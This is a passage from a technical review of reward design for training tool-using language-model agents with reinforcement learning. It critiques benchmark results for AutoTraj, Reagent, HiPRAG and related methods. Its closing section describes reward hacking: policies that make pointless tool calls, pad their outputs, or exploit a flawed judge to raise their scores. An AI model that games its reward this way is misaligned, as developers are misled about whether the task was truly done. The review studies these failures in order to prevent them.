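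An ablation removes one part of a method to see how much that part contributes. Gong and colleagues ran three ablations on four of the benchmarks. The last column leaves out AIME 2024.

| Version | AIME 2024 | GSM8K | 2WikiMultiHopQA | HLE | Average | Average without AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full AutoTraj | 23.33 | 79.98 | 29.50 | 7.00 | 34.95 | 38.83 |
| No trajectory reward | 3.33 | 78.85 | 28.50 | 5.20 | 28.97 | 37.52 |
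| No reinforcement learning | 3.33 | 77.63 | 28.00 | 6.40 | 28.84 | 37.34 |
| No repaired trajectories | 6.67 | 75.82 | 26.50 | 6.10 | 28.77 | 36.14 |

The trajectory reward appears to add 6.0 points here, but only 1.3 when AIME 2024 is excluded. The full version solved seven of the AIME 2024 problems, while the three reduced versions solved one, one and two. The low scores of all three are some evidence that the gap is not just due to an unlucky control, although the full version could have been lucky.

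The 4.1-point gain in the main comparison measures the effect of the trajectory reward, although the paper describes the control inconsistently. According to the appendix, the control had the same data and only the other two rewards, and its scores on these four benchmarks are identical to those of the version without the trajectory reward. Elsewhere, the paper calls the version without repaired trajectories equivalent to the control. If that were true, the gain would also include the effect of better cold-start data.

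Reinforcement learning with only the format and outcome rewards raised the four-benchmark average by just 0.13 points over the cold start. The trajectory reward may be what makes reinforcement learning work in this setting. But the control's training may instead have gone badly, since outcome rewards alone have produced large gains elsewhere, including the 9-point rise in ThinkingBox. Tuning the control and running it several times would help show which explanation is right.

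Gong and colleagues also varied how much data they used for reinforcement learning. With about 4,000 of the roughly 10,000 available questions, AutoTraj was already about as accurate as Tool-Star on several benchmarks, and it kept improving with more. They attribute this efficiency to the trajectory reward. However, AutoTraj and Tool-Star also had different cold starts, so they would need to test AutoTraj without the trajectory reward to show which difference mattered.

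### Why the two reward curves are hard to compare

As further evidence, Gong and colleagues plot the reward on validation questions during training. The curve rises steadily with the trajectory reward, but rises more slowly and fluctuates a lot without it. They conclude that the trajectory reward makes training more stable.

This conclusion may not hold if each curve shows the reward that its own model was trained on, because only the first would then include the trajectory score. Suppose a model gets half its answers fully right and the rest fully wrong, with no format errors. If the average trajectory score of its right answers rises from 1 to 4, its average reward under AutoTraj's formula rises from 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6 to 0.5 × 1.8 = 0.9, even though its accuracy has not changed. Plotting accuracy for both models would avoid this problem.

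*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) also warns against comparing reward levels across different reward formulas, and its results show how misleading a single run can be. It trained models with three different rewards (exact match, F1, and F1 plus a format reward), using three random seeds for each, and measured exact-match accuracy on held-out questions.

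F1 plus format led with two of the seeds. With one of these, the model trained on F1 alone collapsed between steps 130 and 190. With the third seed, which trained for longest, F1 alone reached the highest accuracy of that run, 35.2%. Running only one seed could therefore have suggested that F1 alone was either the least stable reward or the best. A single fluctuating curve for AutoTraj's control is equally weak evidence that leaving out the trajectory reward makes training unstable.

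### Reagent on twelve benchmarks

Fan and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a newer model with 8 billion parameters, to use six tools, including web search, a web browser and a code interpreter. They compared three versions. The first was rewarded only for correct answers. The second added 0.3 times Agent-RRM's score to that reward. The third also used Agent-RRM's written critiques during training: the policy attempted a question, read the critique and tried again, and GRPO compared all the first and second attempts together. No version received critiques at test time.

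| Benchmark | Correctness only | With score | With score and critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA (text) | 34.0 | 36.9 | 43.7 |
| WebWalkerQA | 43.5 | 45.3 | 46.2 |
| HLE | 6.8 | 10.0 | 10.8 |
| xbench | 32.0 | 41.0 | 43.0 |
| HotpotQA | 65.8 | 67.9 | 68.1 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 77.0 | 79.0 | 78.8 |
| Bamboogle | 61.6 | 72.8 | 76.8 |
| MuSiQue | 28.1 | 28.3 | 31.3 |
| AIME 2024 | 50.0 | 53.3 | 60.0 |
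| AIME 2025 | 43.3 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| MATH500 | 90.8 | 92.2 | 93.8 |
| GSM8K | 94.5 | 94.1 | 95.1 |
| Average | 52.3 | 55.9 | 58.1 |

Adding the trajectory reward improved 11 of the 12 results and lowered the GSM8K result by 0.4 points, although Fan and colleagues write that it helped on every benchmark. Almost half of the total gain came from Bamboogle, a small set of questions that each require combining two facts, and xbench, a test of difficult web searches. Without these two, the average gain is 2.3 points.

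These results are more convincing than AutoTraj's because the gains are spread more evenly. Individual benchmarks are still noisy. For example, the gain on Bamboogle is 14 questions out of 125, or about 1.9 standard errors if the two models' results were independent. But chance in the test questions alone would rarely move 11 of 12 results in the same direction. Chance in training is harder to rule out, because each column appears to come from a single trained model, and one lucky run could raise all its scores.

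Adding the trajectory reward raised the number of tasks solved from 35 to 38 out of 103 on the text version of GAIA, which tests general assistants on questions that often take several tools. The model solved four more tasks at the easiest level and two more at the hardest, but three fewer at the middle level, where accuracy fell from 36.5% to 30.8%. This doesn't fit the idea that the reward helps most on longer tasks, but there are too few tasks to rule it out.

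Critiques added another 2.2 points on average and raised the number of GAIA tasks solved from 38 to 45. The policy may have benefited from learning to correct specific mistakes, as Fan and colleagues argue. But it also trained on a second attempt for every first one, so with eight first attempts per question, GRPO would compare 16 rollouts instead of eight. A fair test of the critiques would give the second version 16 rollouts as well.

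The same difficulty affects their experiment on critiques without training. They gave the original Qwen3-8B a critique of its first attempt and let it try again. Its score rose from 46.7% to 56.7% on AIME 2024 and from 21.4% to 25.2% on GAIA. They do not report its score on a second attempt without a critique.

Fan and colleagues tested different weights for the trajectory reward only on AIME 2024 and xbench. Accuracy rose as the weight increased from 0, levelled off between 0.2 and 0.4, and dipped slightly at 0.5. They suggest that a higher weight makes the policy focus on intermediate steps at the expense of the answer. That is plausible, but each AIME 2024 problem is worth 3.3 points, so a slight dip there could come from a single problem.

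### How well can an outcome reward do alone?

A trajectory reward looks more useful if the baseline model was trained badly. Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Explore More, Drift Less* that such poor training is common. They think outcome rewards seem to reach a ceiling on long tasks because researchers sample too few rollouts per task and let the policy drift during training.

They tested this on AppWorld, a simulated world of everyday apps in which an agent completes tasks by writing and running code. They trained Qwen3-14B on 90 tasks and gave a reward only if the final state passed every check. Each update used 32 rollouts per task, and no rollout was used for training twice. The model's average success rate on 168 test tasks rose from 32.4% to 83.2%.

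Training also raised the share of test tasks that the model solved at least once in four attempts, from 58.9% to 93.5%. In ThinkingBox, by contrast, training did not increase the number of tasks that the model could solve at least once.

Pu and colleagues then changed one part of the method at a time and retrained the model.

| Change | Effect on success rate, in points |
|---|---|
| Two updates from each batch of rollouts instead of one | −17.4 |
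| 8 rollouts per task instead of 32 | −16.4 |
| No penalty for drifting from the original model | −7.0 |
| No training on the hardest tasks | −6.0 |
| Averaging the loss within each rollout first | −5.4 |
| Partial credit for passing some checks | −1.8 |

Partial credit had the smallest effect, a drop of 1.8 points. With 168 test tasks and one training run for each change, this is best read as no clear effect. The number of rollouts had a much larger effect, although part of the 16.4-point drop comes from training on a quarter as many rollouts in total. Reagent used eight rollouts per question, so its correctness-only version might have done considerably better with more. Its version with the score might have improved too, and if so, it could have kept its advantage.

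Pu and colleagues based partial credit on the share of unit tests passed, not on a learned score for the trajectory. Their result therefore counts against the claim that a denser reward is necessary, but it does not show that a trajectory reward model would be useless. The share of tests passed does not measure whether the agent searched sensibly or succeeded by luck.

*Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) compared verifiable process rewards, which also credit intermediate work, with outcome rewards alone. It trained Qwen3.5-9B on tasks from SWE-rebench and tested it on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repair problems. The outcome-only model improved for about 15 steps, then fell to roughly its initial level by step 20, while the model with process rewards improved throughout the 30 steps.

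Taken alone, this result strongly supports process rewards, but Pu and colleagues improved the same model without them. They trained it on tasks from the same source with only an outcome reward and a small penalty for attempts that produced no usable patch, and its success rate on the same benchmark rose from 31.3% to 47.9%. The two studies' scores are not directly comparable because they used different software to run the agent and different training settings. Even so, training with outcome rewards evidently does not have to collapse as it did in *Lean4AgenticRL*. Process rewards may make training less sensitive to poor settings, which would be useful but would not necessarily raise the best accuracy a model can reach.

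### The search collection can matter more than the reward

In *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols*, Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2026) compared an outcome reward with three methods that assign credit to individual steps. None of the three uses a trained trajectory reward model, but all aim to improve on the outcome reward. They implemented all four methods in the same software, trained with the same 9,000 questions, and tested on five sets of questions.

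The outcome reward gave the highest average accuracy in three of five combinations of model and tool-call format, beating the next-best method by 0.4 to 2.0 points. In the other two, it trailed the best method by 3.0 and 1.7 points. Changing the format made a larger difference. With the outcome reward, Qwen3-8B scored 49.5% when it called tools in the format it already knew and 42.4% with a different one.

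The document collection affected the comparison even more. Many search agents train on a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. Zhao and colleagues found that it lacked 295,331 of the documents that the question writers had marked as evidence. As a result, 3,321 of the 9,000 training questions had evidence that no search could find. Adding the missing documents raised accuracy by 2 to 6 points, more than the differences between the training methods, and moved the outcome reward from third place to first.

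The missing documents did harm because the policy often guessed. With the outcome reward, it answered 1,697 of the 3,321 questions correctly at least once, probably from memory. For 831 of them, every rollout was right, so GRPO had no differences in reward to learn from. The other 866 produced both right and wrong answers, so on about a tenth of the training set, the outcome reward reinforced remembering or guessing the answer rather than searching well.

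A trajectory reward could reduce this harm by giving guesses a low score, but developers can also add the missing documents or drop the affected questions. When Zhao and colleagues dropped those questions, models trained on the two collections scored within about one point of each other. A trajectory reward tested on an incomplete collection could therefore seem valuable mainly because it compensates for the missing documents. AutoTraj also searches a stored copy of Wikipedia, but Gong and colleagues do not say which version they used or check whether it contains the evidence their questions need.

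Outcome rewards can also favour shortcuts when the data are sound. *Chaining the Evidence* (2026) trained search agents of up to 30 billion parameters with an outcome reward alone and with an outcome reward plus a rubric, which lists criteria that an answer and its citations should meet. With the outcome reward alone, the 30-billion-parameter agent cited fewer web pages and met fewer criteria than it had after the cold start. With the rubric, its outcome reward late in training was also slightly higher. This supports extra rewards for long research tasks, where an agent can often find a plausible answer without checking it. However, the improvement in correctness was small, and the rubric is more specific than AutoTraj's general quality score because it describes what a good answer to each question should establish.

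### What developers of larger models do

AutoTraj and Reagent tested models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Fan and colleagues say they do not know how their method would work on larger models. A larger policy may already avoid the obvious mistakes that a small judge can detect, but researchers can also pair it with a better judge.

*ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) trained a much larger model, GLM 4.6 (355 billion parameters), for one pass with rubric-based rewards on simulated customer-support work. The model improved by 11.4 points on held-out tasks of the same kind, 7.4 points on a separate test of retail customer service, and 6.8 points on Toolathlon, which includes different work such as managing servers and grading coursework. The share of tasks it solved in all three attempts rose from 9.3% to 17.6%. These gains are relative to the model before training, so they show that training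 on rubrics can work at this scale and carry over to other tasks, but not that it works better than training on an outcome reward.

*Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* (2026), a report from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, adds a process score for tool calling to a 35-billion-parameter model called Agents-A1. A language model checks what share of a task's criteria each rollout met. Unlike AutoTraj, Agents-A1 uses the score only for failures:

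$$A_i = \begin{cases} A_i^{\text{out}} & \text{if rollout } i \text{ succeeds} \\ A_i^{\text{out}} + 0.5\,A_i^{\text{proc}} & \text{if rollout } i \text{ fails} \end{cases}$$

Here $A_i^{\text{out}}$ is the usual advantage from the outcome reward, and $A_i^{\text{proc}}$ compares the rollout's process score with those of the other failures. The developers reason that a successful rollout has already met every criterion, so scoring it again would count the same thing twice, while failures differ in how close they came to succeeding.

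This lets the policy learn when every rollout fails, which AutoTraj's gate prevents. It can also reinforce a failed rollout when another succeeds. In a group of eight with one success, each failure has an outcome advantage of −0.38. A failure with a process score more than 0.76 standard deviations above the average failure then has a positive total advantage, so training makes it more likely. This helps if the criteria measure real progress, but does harm if an agent can meet most of them without getting closer to finishing the task.

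Agents-A1's results do not isolate the effect of the trajectory reward, because the gains reflect both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The model that specialised in tool calling improved from 26.0% to 44.2% on VitaBench, a test of everyday services such as food delivery, and from 32.5% to 82.5% on τ²-Bench, which simulates customer service. But the starting model's official score on τ²-Bench was 81.2%, and the 32.5% comes from the laboratory's own attempt to reproduce it. The gain on τ²-Bench could therefore be anywhere from 1.3 to 50 points.

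*Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), a report on a model for scientific work, takes the opposite approach. The outcome reward decides whether a rollout succeeded, and process weights adjust the credit for individual actions only where the advantage is positive. This is meant to avoid reinforcing invalid or repeated tool calls in successful rollouts, while leaving the penalty for failure unchanged. Agents-A1 addresses a different weakness of the outcome reward, and is meant to help the model learn more from failures.

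*Each Prompt Matters* (2025) describes a larger model, with hundreds of billions of parameters, that the e-commerce company Shopee trained partly on tool use. Its developers also moved away from the kind of reward model that AutoTraj uses, because they found that reward models trained on pairs of responses often gave inconsistent scores to rollouts near the group's average. Under GRPO, a small scoring error near the average can turn a negative advantage into a positive one, so that training reinforces a worse-than-average attempt. The developers switched to a reward model that reasons in writing and then judges whether a response is better than, similar to or worse than a reference answer.

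According to *GLM-5* (2026), the model's general training combines three kinds of reward: fixed rules, reward models that score outcomes, and language models that write judgments. The report describes the written judgments as harder to exploit but more variable, and the mixture is meant to offset the weaknesses of each kind. This part of the training concerns general response quality, so it is not direct evidence about scoring tool-use trajectories.

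Written judgments also take a lot of computation. *AgentOmnia* (2026), which trains agents on a wide range of applications, reports that computing such rewards is a main limit on training speed. It scores each rollout with a fixed rule, a rubric or both, depending on the task, and reduces every result to 0 or 1. This discards the fine distinctions between trajectories that AutoTraj and Reagent are meant to capture, but it also keeps one correct rollout from earning more reward than another just because an uncertain judge scored it slightly higher.

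## How do the combined rewards change the way a model uses tools?

Changing the reward changes how often a model calls tools and how much it writes between calls. AutoTraj's trajectories are about half as long as those of the control trained without a trajectory reward. Experiments with other methods suggest that policies make too many tool calls when the reward only encourages calling, and too few when it only discourages it. Most of this evidence comes from methods that use fixed rules or prompted language models to compute rewards. AutoTraj uses a trained trajectory reward model, but Gong and colleagues report only trajectory length, not the number of tool calls.

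### AutoTraj's shorter trajectories

Gong and colleagues measured the average trajectory length in tokens across their nine benchmarks. AutoTIR is the model that generated AutoTraj's first trajectories.

| Model | All answers | Correct answers only |
|---|---|---|
| AutoTIR | 236 | 176 |
| AutoTraj | 251 | 165 |
| Control (no trajectory reward) | 531 | 486 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, untrained | 653 | 533 |
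| Tool-Star | 1,079 | 577 |
| ToRL | 1,960 | 1,968 |

On average, AutoTraj's trajectories are 53% shorter than the control's. This average seems to count every question equally, so the 1,319 simple word problems in GSM8K have a large effect on it. If every benchmark counts equally, AutoTraj averages 311 tokens and the control 568, a reduction of 45%. The reduction is largest on easy problems, at 68% on GSM8K, compared with 32% on HotpotQA and only 16% on MuSiQue, where questions require several facts.

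Gong and colleagues describe AutoTraj as nearly five times as efficient as Tool-Star, but the ratio calculated from their figures is 4.3 for all answers and 3.5 for correct ones. The first ratio is higher because Tool-Star writes much more when it fails. Even the second is approximate, since the two models answered different questions correctly.

Length is also a poor measure of tool use. The paper does not specify whether the token count includes the text that tools return. If it does, making one fewer search could cut the count by hundreds of tokens. Otherwise, AutoTraj could be making just as many searches with less reasoning around them.

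Short trajectories can still contain needless calls, as two of the paper's examples show. In one, AutoTraj runs Python to compute (16 − 3 − 4) × 2 and imports a numerical library that the code never uses. In the other, it uses a date library to add 7,200 seconds, or two hours, to 2:30 p.m.

### Where the brevity comes from

AutoTraj could have acquired a bias toward short trajectories from both the cold start and the reward model. In the cold start, AutoTIR already wrote short trajectories, the quality formula gave the full length score to the shortest correct attempt, and the repair prompts included instructions to reason concisely. The reward model learned to score repaired trajectories above the originals. If the repairs were usually shorter, it may have learned to score short trajectories higher in general. Gong and colleagues do not compare the lengths of the original and repaired trajectories.

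The control was trained on the same cold-start data but averages 531 tokens, so the data alone cannot explain AutoTraj's shorter outputs. The paper does not report output lengths between the cold start and reinforcement learning, so the trajectory reward may have shortened the policy's output or stopped reinforcement learning from lengthening it.

GRPO can lengthen wrong answers even when the reward does not depend on length. Its objective averages the loss over the tokens in each rollout, so a wrong answer that is twice as long receives half the penalty per token. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the control's correct answers are long too.

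A useful test would be to replace the trajectory reward with a simple length penalty. If the resulting policy were as accurate as AutoTraj and its trajectories were as short, the reward model would have added little beyond rewarding short trajectories.

### AutoTraj's score on its own quality formula

Gong and colleagues also used their quality formula to score each model's correct answers. AutoTraj averaged 0.88, the control 0.78 and Tool-Star 0.79. AutoTraj's higher score is weak evidence that it reasons better, because they used the same formula to select its cold-start examples and the repairs that its reward model was trained to prefer.

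The comparison measures only hedge words and repetition, not length, because each model produced one trajectory per question, which counts as its own shortest correct attempt and gets the full length score. If the two models repeat themselves equally, the gap of 0.10 between AutoTraj and the control means that the share of correct trajectories without a listed hedge word is 25 percentage points higher for AutoTraj.

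The averages also include a score of 0 for any benchmark on which a model answered nothing correctly. Neither the untrained model nor R1-Searcher, an earlier search agent, solved any AIME 2025 problems. Without that benchmark, the untrained model averages 0.85, R1-Searcher 0.88 and AutoTraj 0.89. Most of AutoTraj's apparent lead over these two models therefore reflects its ability to solve AIME problems, not the quality of its trajectories.

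The control still averages only 0.78 on the remaining benchmarks, below the untrained model. This is surprising because every trajectory in its cold start had passed the quality formula and contained no listed hedge word. Probably the control drifted from this style during reinforcement learning, and the trajectory reward kept AutoTraj closer to it.

### Rewards for calling tools

Some developers reward tool calls directly. Qin, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Learn the Ropes, Then Trust the Wins*, trained a 32-billion-parameter model to solve competition mathematics with a code interpreter. Their reward is the sum of an outcome reward, a format reward and a reward for calling tools. A rule, rather than a trained judge, determines the tool-call reward.

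Without the tool-call reward, the policy soon switched from writing code to reasoning in plain text, because its early programs often failed. The common errors were missing imports, undefined variables, wrong indentation and not printing the result.

A constant tool-call reward taught the policy to use the interpreter, but the number of turns kept growing until the policy ran out of room for a final answer and accuracy fell. Qin and colleagues therefore start with a strong tool-call reward and reduce it during training, so the policy first learns to use the tool and then optimizes for accuracy.

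Adding this reward to self-imitation, which trains the policy again on its own past successes, raised scores on AIME 2024 and 2025 by 0.5 to 5.0 points in all eight comparisons. The comparisons covered two models and two length limits.

Results on other tasks were less consistent. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, adding the tool-call reward lowered one 7-billion-parameter model's success rate from 87.5% to 83.8%. The paper also shows a drop from 90.6% to 85.2% on simulated household tasks, but this may be a copying error, since all seven household scores for the version without the reward are identical to those of a smaller model trained with a different algorithm.

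A model can still call tools often after the tool-call reward is reduced. Qin and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model made about 14 calls per factual question, which they attribute to the early encouragement to explore. Its accuracy was higher than Search-R1's on HotpotQA (46.9% against 37.0%) but lower on PopQA (34.5% against 39.7%), where most questions need only one fact. The extra searching may help with multi-part questions, but these results show no benefit on simple ones.

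### Rewards for choosing the right tool

A reward can also depend on which tool the policy calls. Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *OPENREWARD*, trained a judge that compares two long answers and can search Wikipedia, scientific papers or medical literature for evidence. The judge is a reward model, but during this training it is the policy. It receives a reward of 1 for choosing the better answer and, only if that choice is correct, up to 0.5 more for selecting suitable tools. A rule assigns both rewards.

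Hu and colleagues found that the outcome reward alone led to "lazy searching", in which the judge wrote shorter responses, avoided its tools and became less accurate. When they gave the tool reward regardless of the judgment, the judge searched too much during training and in later tests. They describe these changes in words and reward curves but don't count searches, so the size of the effect is unclear.

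Without the gate, the judge can earn reward for a suitable search even when all its judgments are wrong. Training then encourages searches that did not lead to a correct judgment.

The gate does not prevent needless searches when every judgment is correct, because the training signal then comes entirely from differences in the tool reward. This may have done little harm in Hu and colleagues' experiment, because they designed the questions to need outside evidence. On easier questions, it could train a policy to search even when it could answer without searching.

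Doubling the weight of the tool reward made no statistically significant difference to accuracy. The model with the higher weight scored 89.6% and the original scored 86.9%. But Hu and colleagues report 91.3% for the original in their main results, so differences of a few points between their runs are hard to interpret.

### Balancing completed work against tool calls

*ASTRA* provides a clearer test, because it compares three trajectory rewards in otherwise identical training runs. All three are rules. Each training question has $n$ sub-tasks with known answers. If the policy solves $\hat{n}$ of them with $c$ tool calls, its recall is $r = \hat{n}/n$ and its precision is $p = \hat{n}/c$. The F1 reward combines the two:

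$$R = \frac{2pr}{p+r} = \frac{2\hat{n}}{n+c}$$

Suppose a question has four sub-tasks.

| Rollout | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solves 1 sub-task with 1 call | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Solves all 4 with 4 calls | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Solves all 4 with 12 calls | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

A reward based only on recall does not penalize the eight extra calls in the last rollout. With precision alone, a policy can get the maximum reward by solving one easy sub-task and stopping. Only F1 scores the second rollout above both of the others.

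F1 also puts a limit on how many calls a sub-task is worth. If the policy has already solved $\hat{n}$ sub-tasks, then making $k$ more calls to solve another raises the reward only if

$$k < \frac{n+c}{\hat{n}}$$

Once the policy has solved three of the four sub-tasks with three calls, solving the last one increases its reward if it takes at most two more calls. If it takes three more, the reward falls from 0.86 to 0.80.

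The experimental results matched these incentives. With recall alone, the number of turns grew rapidly until training collapsed. With precision alone, the number of turns dropped sharply, and training collapsed later. With F1, both remained stable. *ASTRA* plots the number of turns without giving exact counts, but it does report how the models trained with F1 behaved on the multi-turn part of the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard.

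| Model | Stage | Steps per sub-task | Tokens per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters | Original | 2.5 | 380 |
| | After cold start | 3.1 | 172 |
| | After reinforcement learning | 3.2 | 238 |
| 32 billion parameters | Original | 3.7 | 362 |
| | After cold start | 3.1 | 192 |
| | After reinforcement learning | 3.1 | 318 |

Reinforcement learning barely changed the number of steps, but each step became 39% longer in the smaller model and 66% longer in the larger one. This makes sense because the F1 reward penalizes tool calls but not words. A model can therefore make few tool calls while writing more, so AutoTraj's token counts can't be used to measure how often it calls tools.

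*ASTRA*'s models also got better at handling tasks where a function they need is missing. The cold start lowered the smaller model's score on these tasks from 39.5% to 25.5%, but reinforcement learning raised it to 56.0%. This rise accounts for about four fifths of the smaller model's overall gain from reinforcement learning on the multi-turn tests. The larger model's score fell from 52.5% to 40.0% after the cold start, then rose to 65.5% after reinforcement learning.

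The F1 reward probably contributed to the improvement, since calling an unsuitable tool lowers precision. But *ASTRA* also added irrelevant tools to every training question, so the policy had to learn which ones to ignore. Because training without those extra tools gave the worst performance of the three arrangements *ASTRA* tested, the improvement cannot be credited to the reward alone.

### Needless and missing searches

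Wu and colleagues measured how HiPRAG's process bonus affected two kinds of mistake: unnecessary searches and missing searches. They counted a faulty step without a search as a missing search. To identify both mistakes, they used the same judgments by prompted language models that set the bonus.

The bonus reduced both kinds of mistake in all six combinations of model and training algorithm. For the 7-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO, needless searches fell from 5.2% to 2.3% of all searches, and the share of non-search steps that contained an error fell from 43.3% to 32.6%. The paper's abstract compares the 2.3% with over 27% from earlier work, which greatly exaggerates the effect of the bonus.

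Wu and colleagues also trained a 3-billion-parameter model with versions of the bonus that considered only one kind of mistake.

| Bonus considers | Needless searches | Missing searches | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither (no bonus) | 6.1% | 47.5% | 59.3% |
| Needless searches only | 4.9% | 52.7% | 58.8% |
| Missing searches only | 6.6% | 16.9% | 63.3% |
| Both | 4.9% | 38.1% | 64.1% |

When the reward covered only needless searches, the policy searched too little and accuracy fell slightly. When it covered only missing searches, errors in steps without a search fell greatly, but needless searches rose slightly. This second version also produced most of the gain in accuracy, so teaching this model to search when it lacked knowledge was more useful than teaching it to avoid needless searches.

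One row of this comparison may be wrong. The models in the second and fourth rows have identical rates of needless searches on all seven benchmarks, to one decimal place, which would be very unlikely for two separately trained models. Their figures for missing searches differ.

The number of searches fell as well. With the same 3-billion-parameter model, Search-R1 averaged 2.45 searches per question and HiPRAG averaged 1.75. HiPRAG searched almost exactly once per question on the three datasets whose questions mostly need a single fact, and between 2.0 and 2.6 times on the other four. It had learned to avoid repeated searches on simple questions, but it still searched once instead of answering from memory.

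Wu and colleagues report 19% fewer searches on average than β-GRPO, an earlier method whose reward uses the model's confidence. They give β-GRPO's average as 2.15 searches, but its seven published results average 1.95, which would make the reduction 10%.

### Does the model use what it finds?

None of these measures directly shows whether the policy uses a tool's result. HiPRAG's test for needless searches checks only whether the policy could have answered the query without searching, so an irrelevant search can pass if the policy does not know the answer.

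In one of Wu and colleagues' examples, the question is where the performer of "Slow Down (Lacy J. Dalton Song)" was born. The model trained without the bonus left out the name in brackets and searched for the performer of "Slow Down". It found three other artists, repeated the search with the same result, and then looked up each artist's birthplace. The automatic check flagged the search for Selena Gomez's birthplace, because the model could give it without searching. But the more basic mistake was that none of the five searches was about Dalton. The model trained with the bonus took her name from the question and found the answer with one search.

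The test for missing searches is also imprecise. It counts any factual or logical error in a step without a search, including errors that a search would not have fixed. The rate also depends on how many steps the policy takes without searching. If the policy makes 40 errors in 100 such steps and later 20 errors in 50, the rate stays at 40% even though the number of errors has halved.

Wu and colleagues checked the judgments by hand on 200 trajectories. The judgments were correct for 98.3% of searches and 95.6% of steps without a search. This is accurate enough to guide training, but the 1.7% error rate on searches is close to the 2.3% of searches judged needless, so the true share of needless searches could be considerably different.

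A trained reward model that reads the whole trajectory could in principle detect when a policy ignored a result or followed the wrong lead. The grading instructions for Reagent's reward model cover some of these faults, such as calls to irrelevant tools. However, Reagent's published gains are in accuracy, which cannot show whether such faults became rarer.

### What the format reward changes

A format reward teaches the policy to write calls the software can run, but not useful ones. A Python program can be enclosed in correct tags and still use an undefined variable. The coding errors that Qin and colleagues' policy came to avoid were of this kind, so a reward for correct tags would not have prevented them.

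HiPRAG requires the policy to divide its reasoning into marked steps, each with a conclusion and, if needed, a search. This format also lets the judges find and score each step. Wu and colleagues' trained models followed the format in 96.3% of test trajectories.

The new format had little effect on accuracy by itself. When Wu and colleagues applied it without the process bonus, average accuracy rose from 60.3% to 61.2% with Search-R1 and fell from 62.5% to 62.1% with β-GRPO. The format therefore helped mainly by making the process bonus possible.

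The higher format weights that lowered HiPRAG's accuracy also made its searching slightly worse. As the weight rose from 0.2 to 0.4 and 0.6, needless searches rose from 4.9% to 5.2% and 5.4%. Missing searches stayed at about 38% at a weight of 0.4 and reached 41.0% at 0.6. Wu and colleagues warn that a high weight could teach the policy to write a single well-formed step without searching.

It is unclear how much a format reward still matters after a cold start. AutoTraj's policy had seen thousands of correctly formatted examples before reinforcement learning, but Gong and colleagues never tested that stage without the format penalty.

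Reagent and *ASTRA* suggest that a good cold start can make a separate format reward unnecessary. After a cold start, both improved during reinforcement learning without one. A malformed call still makes the policy less likely to finish the task, because the call returns no result.

HiPRAG, which has no cold start, compared an instruction-tuned model with a base model. The instruction-tuned model earned higher rewards early in training because it learned the format sooner, but the base model caught up and finished slightly more accurate, at 65.4% against 64.1%. To measure what the format reward adds after a cold start, researchers would need to train the same model from the same cold start with and without that reward, and count malformed calls as well as correct answers.

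## How can a trajectory reward go wrong?

A trajectory reward model only approximates what its developers want, and reinforcement learning searches for trajectories that the model scores highly. If some of those trajectories are poor, the policy may learn to produce them, which researchers call over-optimisation. In published training runs, policies have made pointless tool calls, repeated useless commands and padded their solutions to raise such scores. None of these cases come from AutoTraj or Reagent, but both methods also rely on a trained judge.

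### A rising score and falling quality

After the cold start, AutoTraj's policy writes trajectories similar to those its reward model learned from. Reinforcement learning then moves the policy away from these examples, so the reward model has to score trajectories unlike any it has seen. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reports that a high score usually goes with real quality early in training. Under strong optimisation, the policy reaches outputs that were rare in the reward model's training data, and the score then depends mostly on superficial features.

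Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI measured this effect in 2022. They treated one large reward model as the truth, trained smaller reward models on its labels, and optimised policies against the smaller ones. The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the large model's score rose and then fell. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and its starting point, the large model's score followed

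$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\ln d)$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants that depend on the smaller reward model. The score peaks at $d = e^{a/b-1}$, and further training makes the policy worse. These policies wrote single answers to text prompts and used no tools.

Newer experiments suggest that a judge's accuracy poorly predicts how easily a policy can exploit it. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) trained policies in 36 GRPO runs with a judge's verdict as the only reward. It compared predictors of which flaws the policies would exploit, scoring them on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best predictor combined how often the policy already produced a type of bad answer with how readily the judge accepted it. It scored 0.595 higher than a predictor based on the judge's accuracy on a fixed set of answers, which therefore scored at most 0.405, worse than chance. A reward model could therefore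 do well on a benchmark such as Plan-RewardBench and still be easy to exploit.

A policy can only exploit a flaw that it comes across. In one test, the judge accepted any answer that was not in a box. One policy began to exploit this flaw at step 150, after the judge had accepted about 300 unboxed answers out of roughly 38,400. Another policy, which the researchers had not primed to write unboxed answers, produced only five in 76,800 attempts and never exploited the flaw. The cold start may matter here too, because it changes what the policy tries.

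A rising average success rate can also hide a fault that is getting worse. *CriticHack* (2026) trained robots with a learned visual reward and found that task success could rise while the robots also handled the wrong object more often. A tool-using policy could likewise answer more questions correctly while making more unsupported claims, so developers need to track specific faults as well as accuracy.

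### Keeping the policy close and the judge up to date

The usual defence is the KL penalty for drifting from the reference model. If training found the policy with the best balance of score $r$ and penalty, that policy would produce each trajectory $\tau$ with probability

$$\pi^*(\tau) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau)\, e^{\,r(\tau)/\beta}$$

Suppose one in a million of the reference model's trajectories contains a trick that raises the score by 0.2, and all the others score the same. With $\beta = 0.1$, the trick becomes about $e^2$, or 7, times as common, which is still very rare. With $\beta = 0.01$, the factor is $e^{20}$, or about 485 million, and almost every trajectory contains the trick. The penalty works only if $\beta$ is large enough relative to the trick's effect on the score, but a large $\beta$ also limits real improvements. GRPO rescales rewards within each group, which makes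 it harder to choose a suitable $\beta$.

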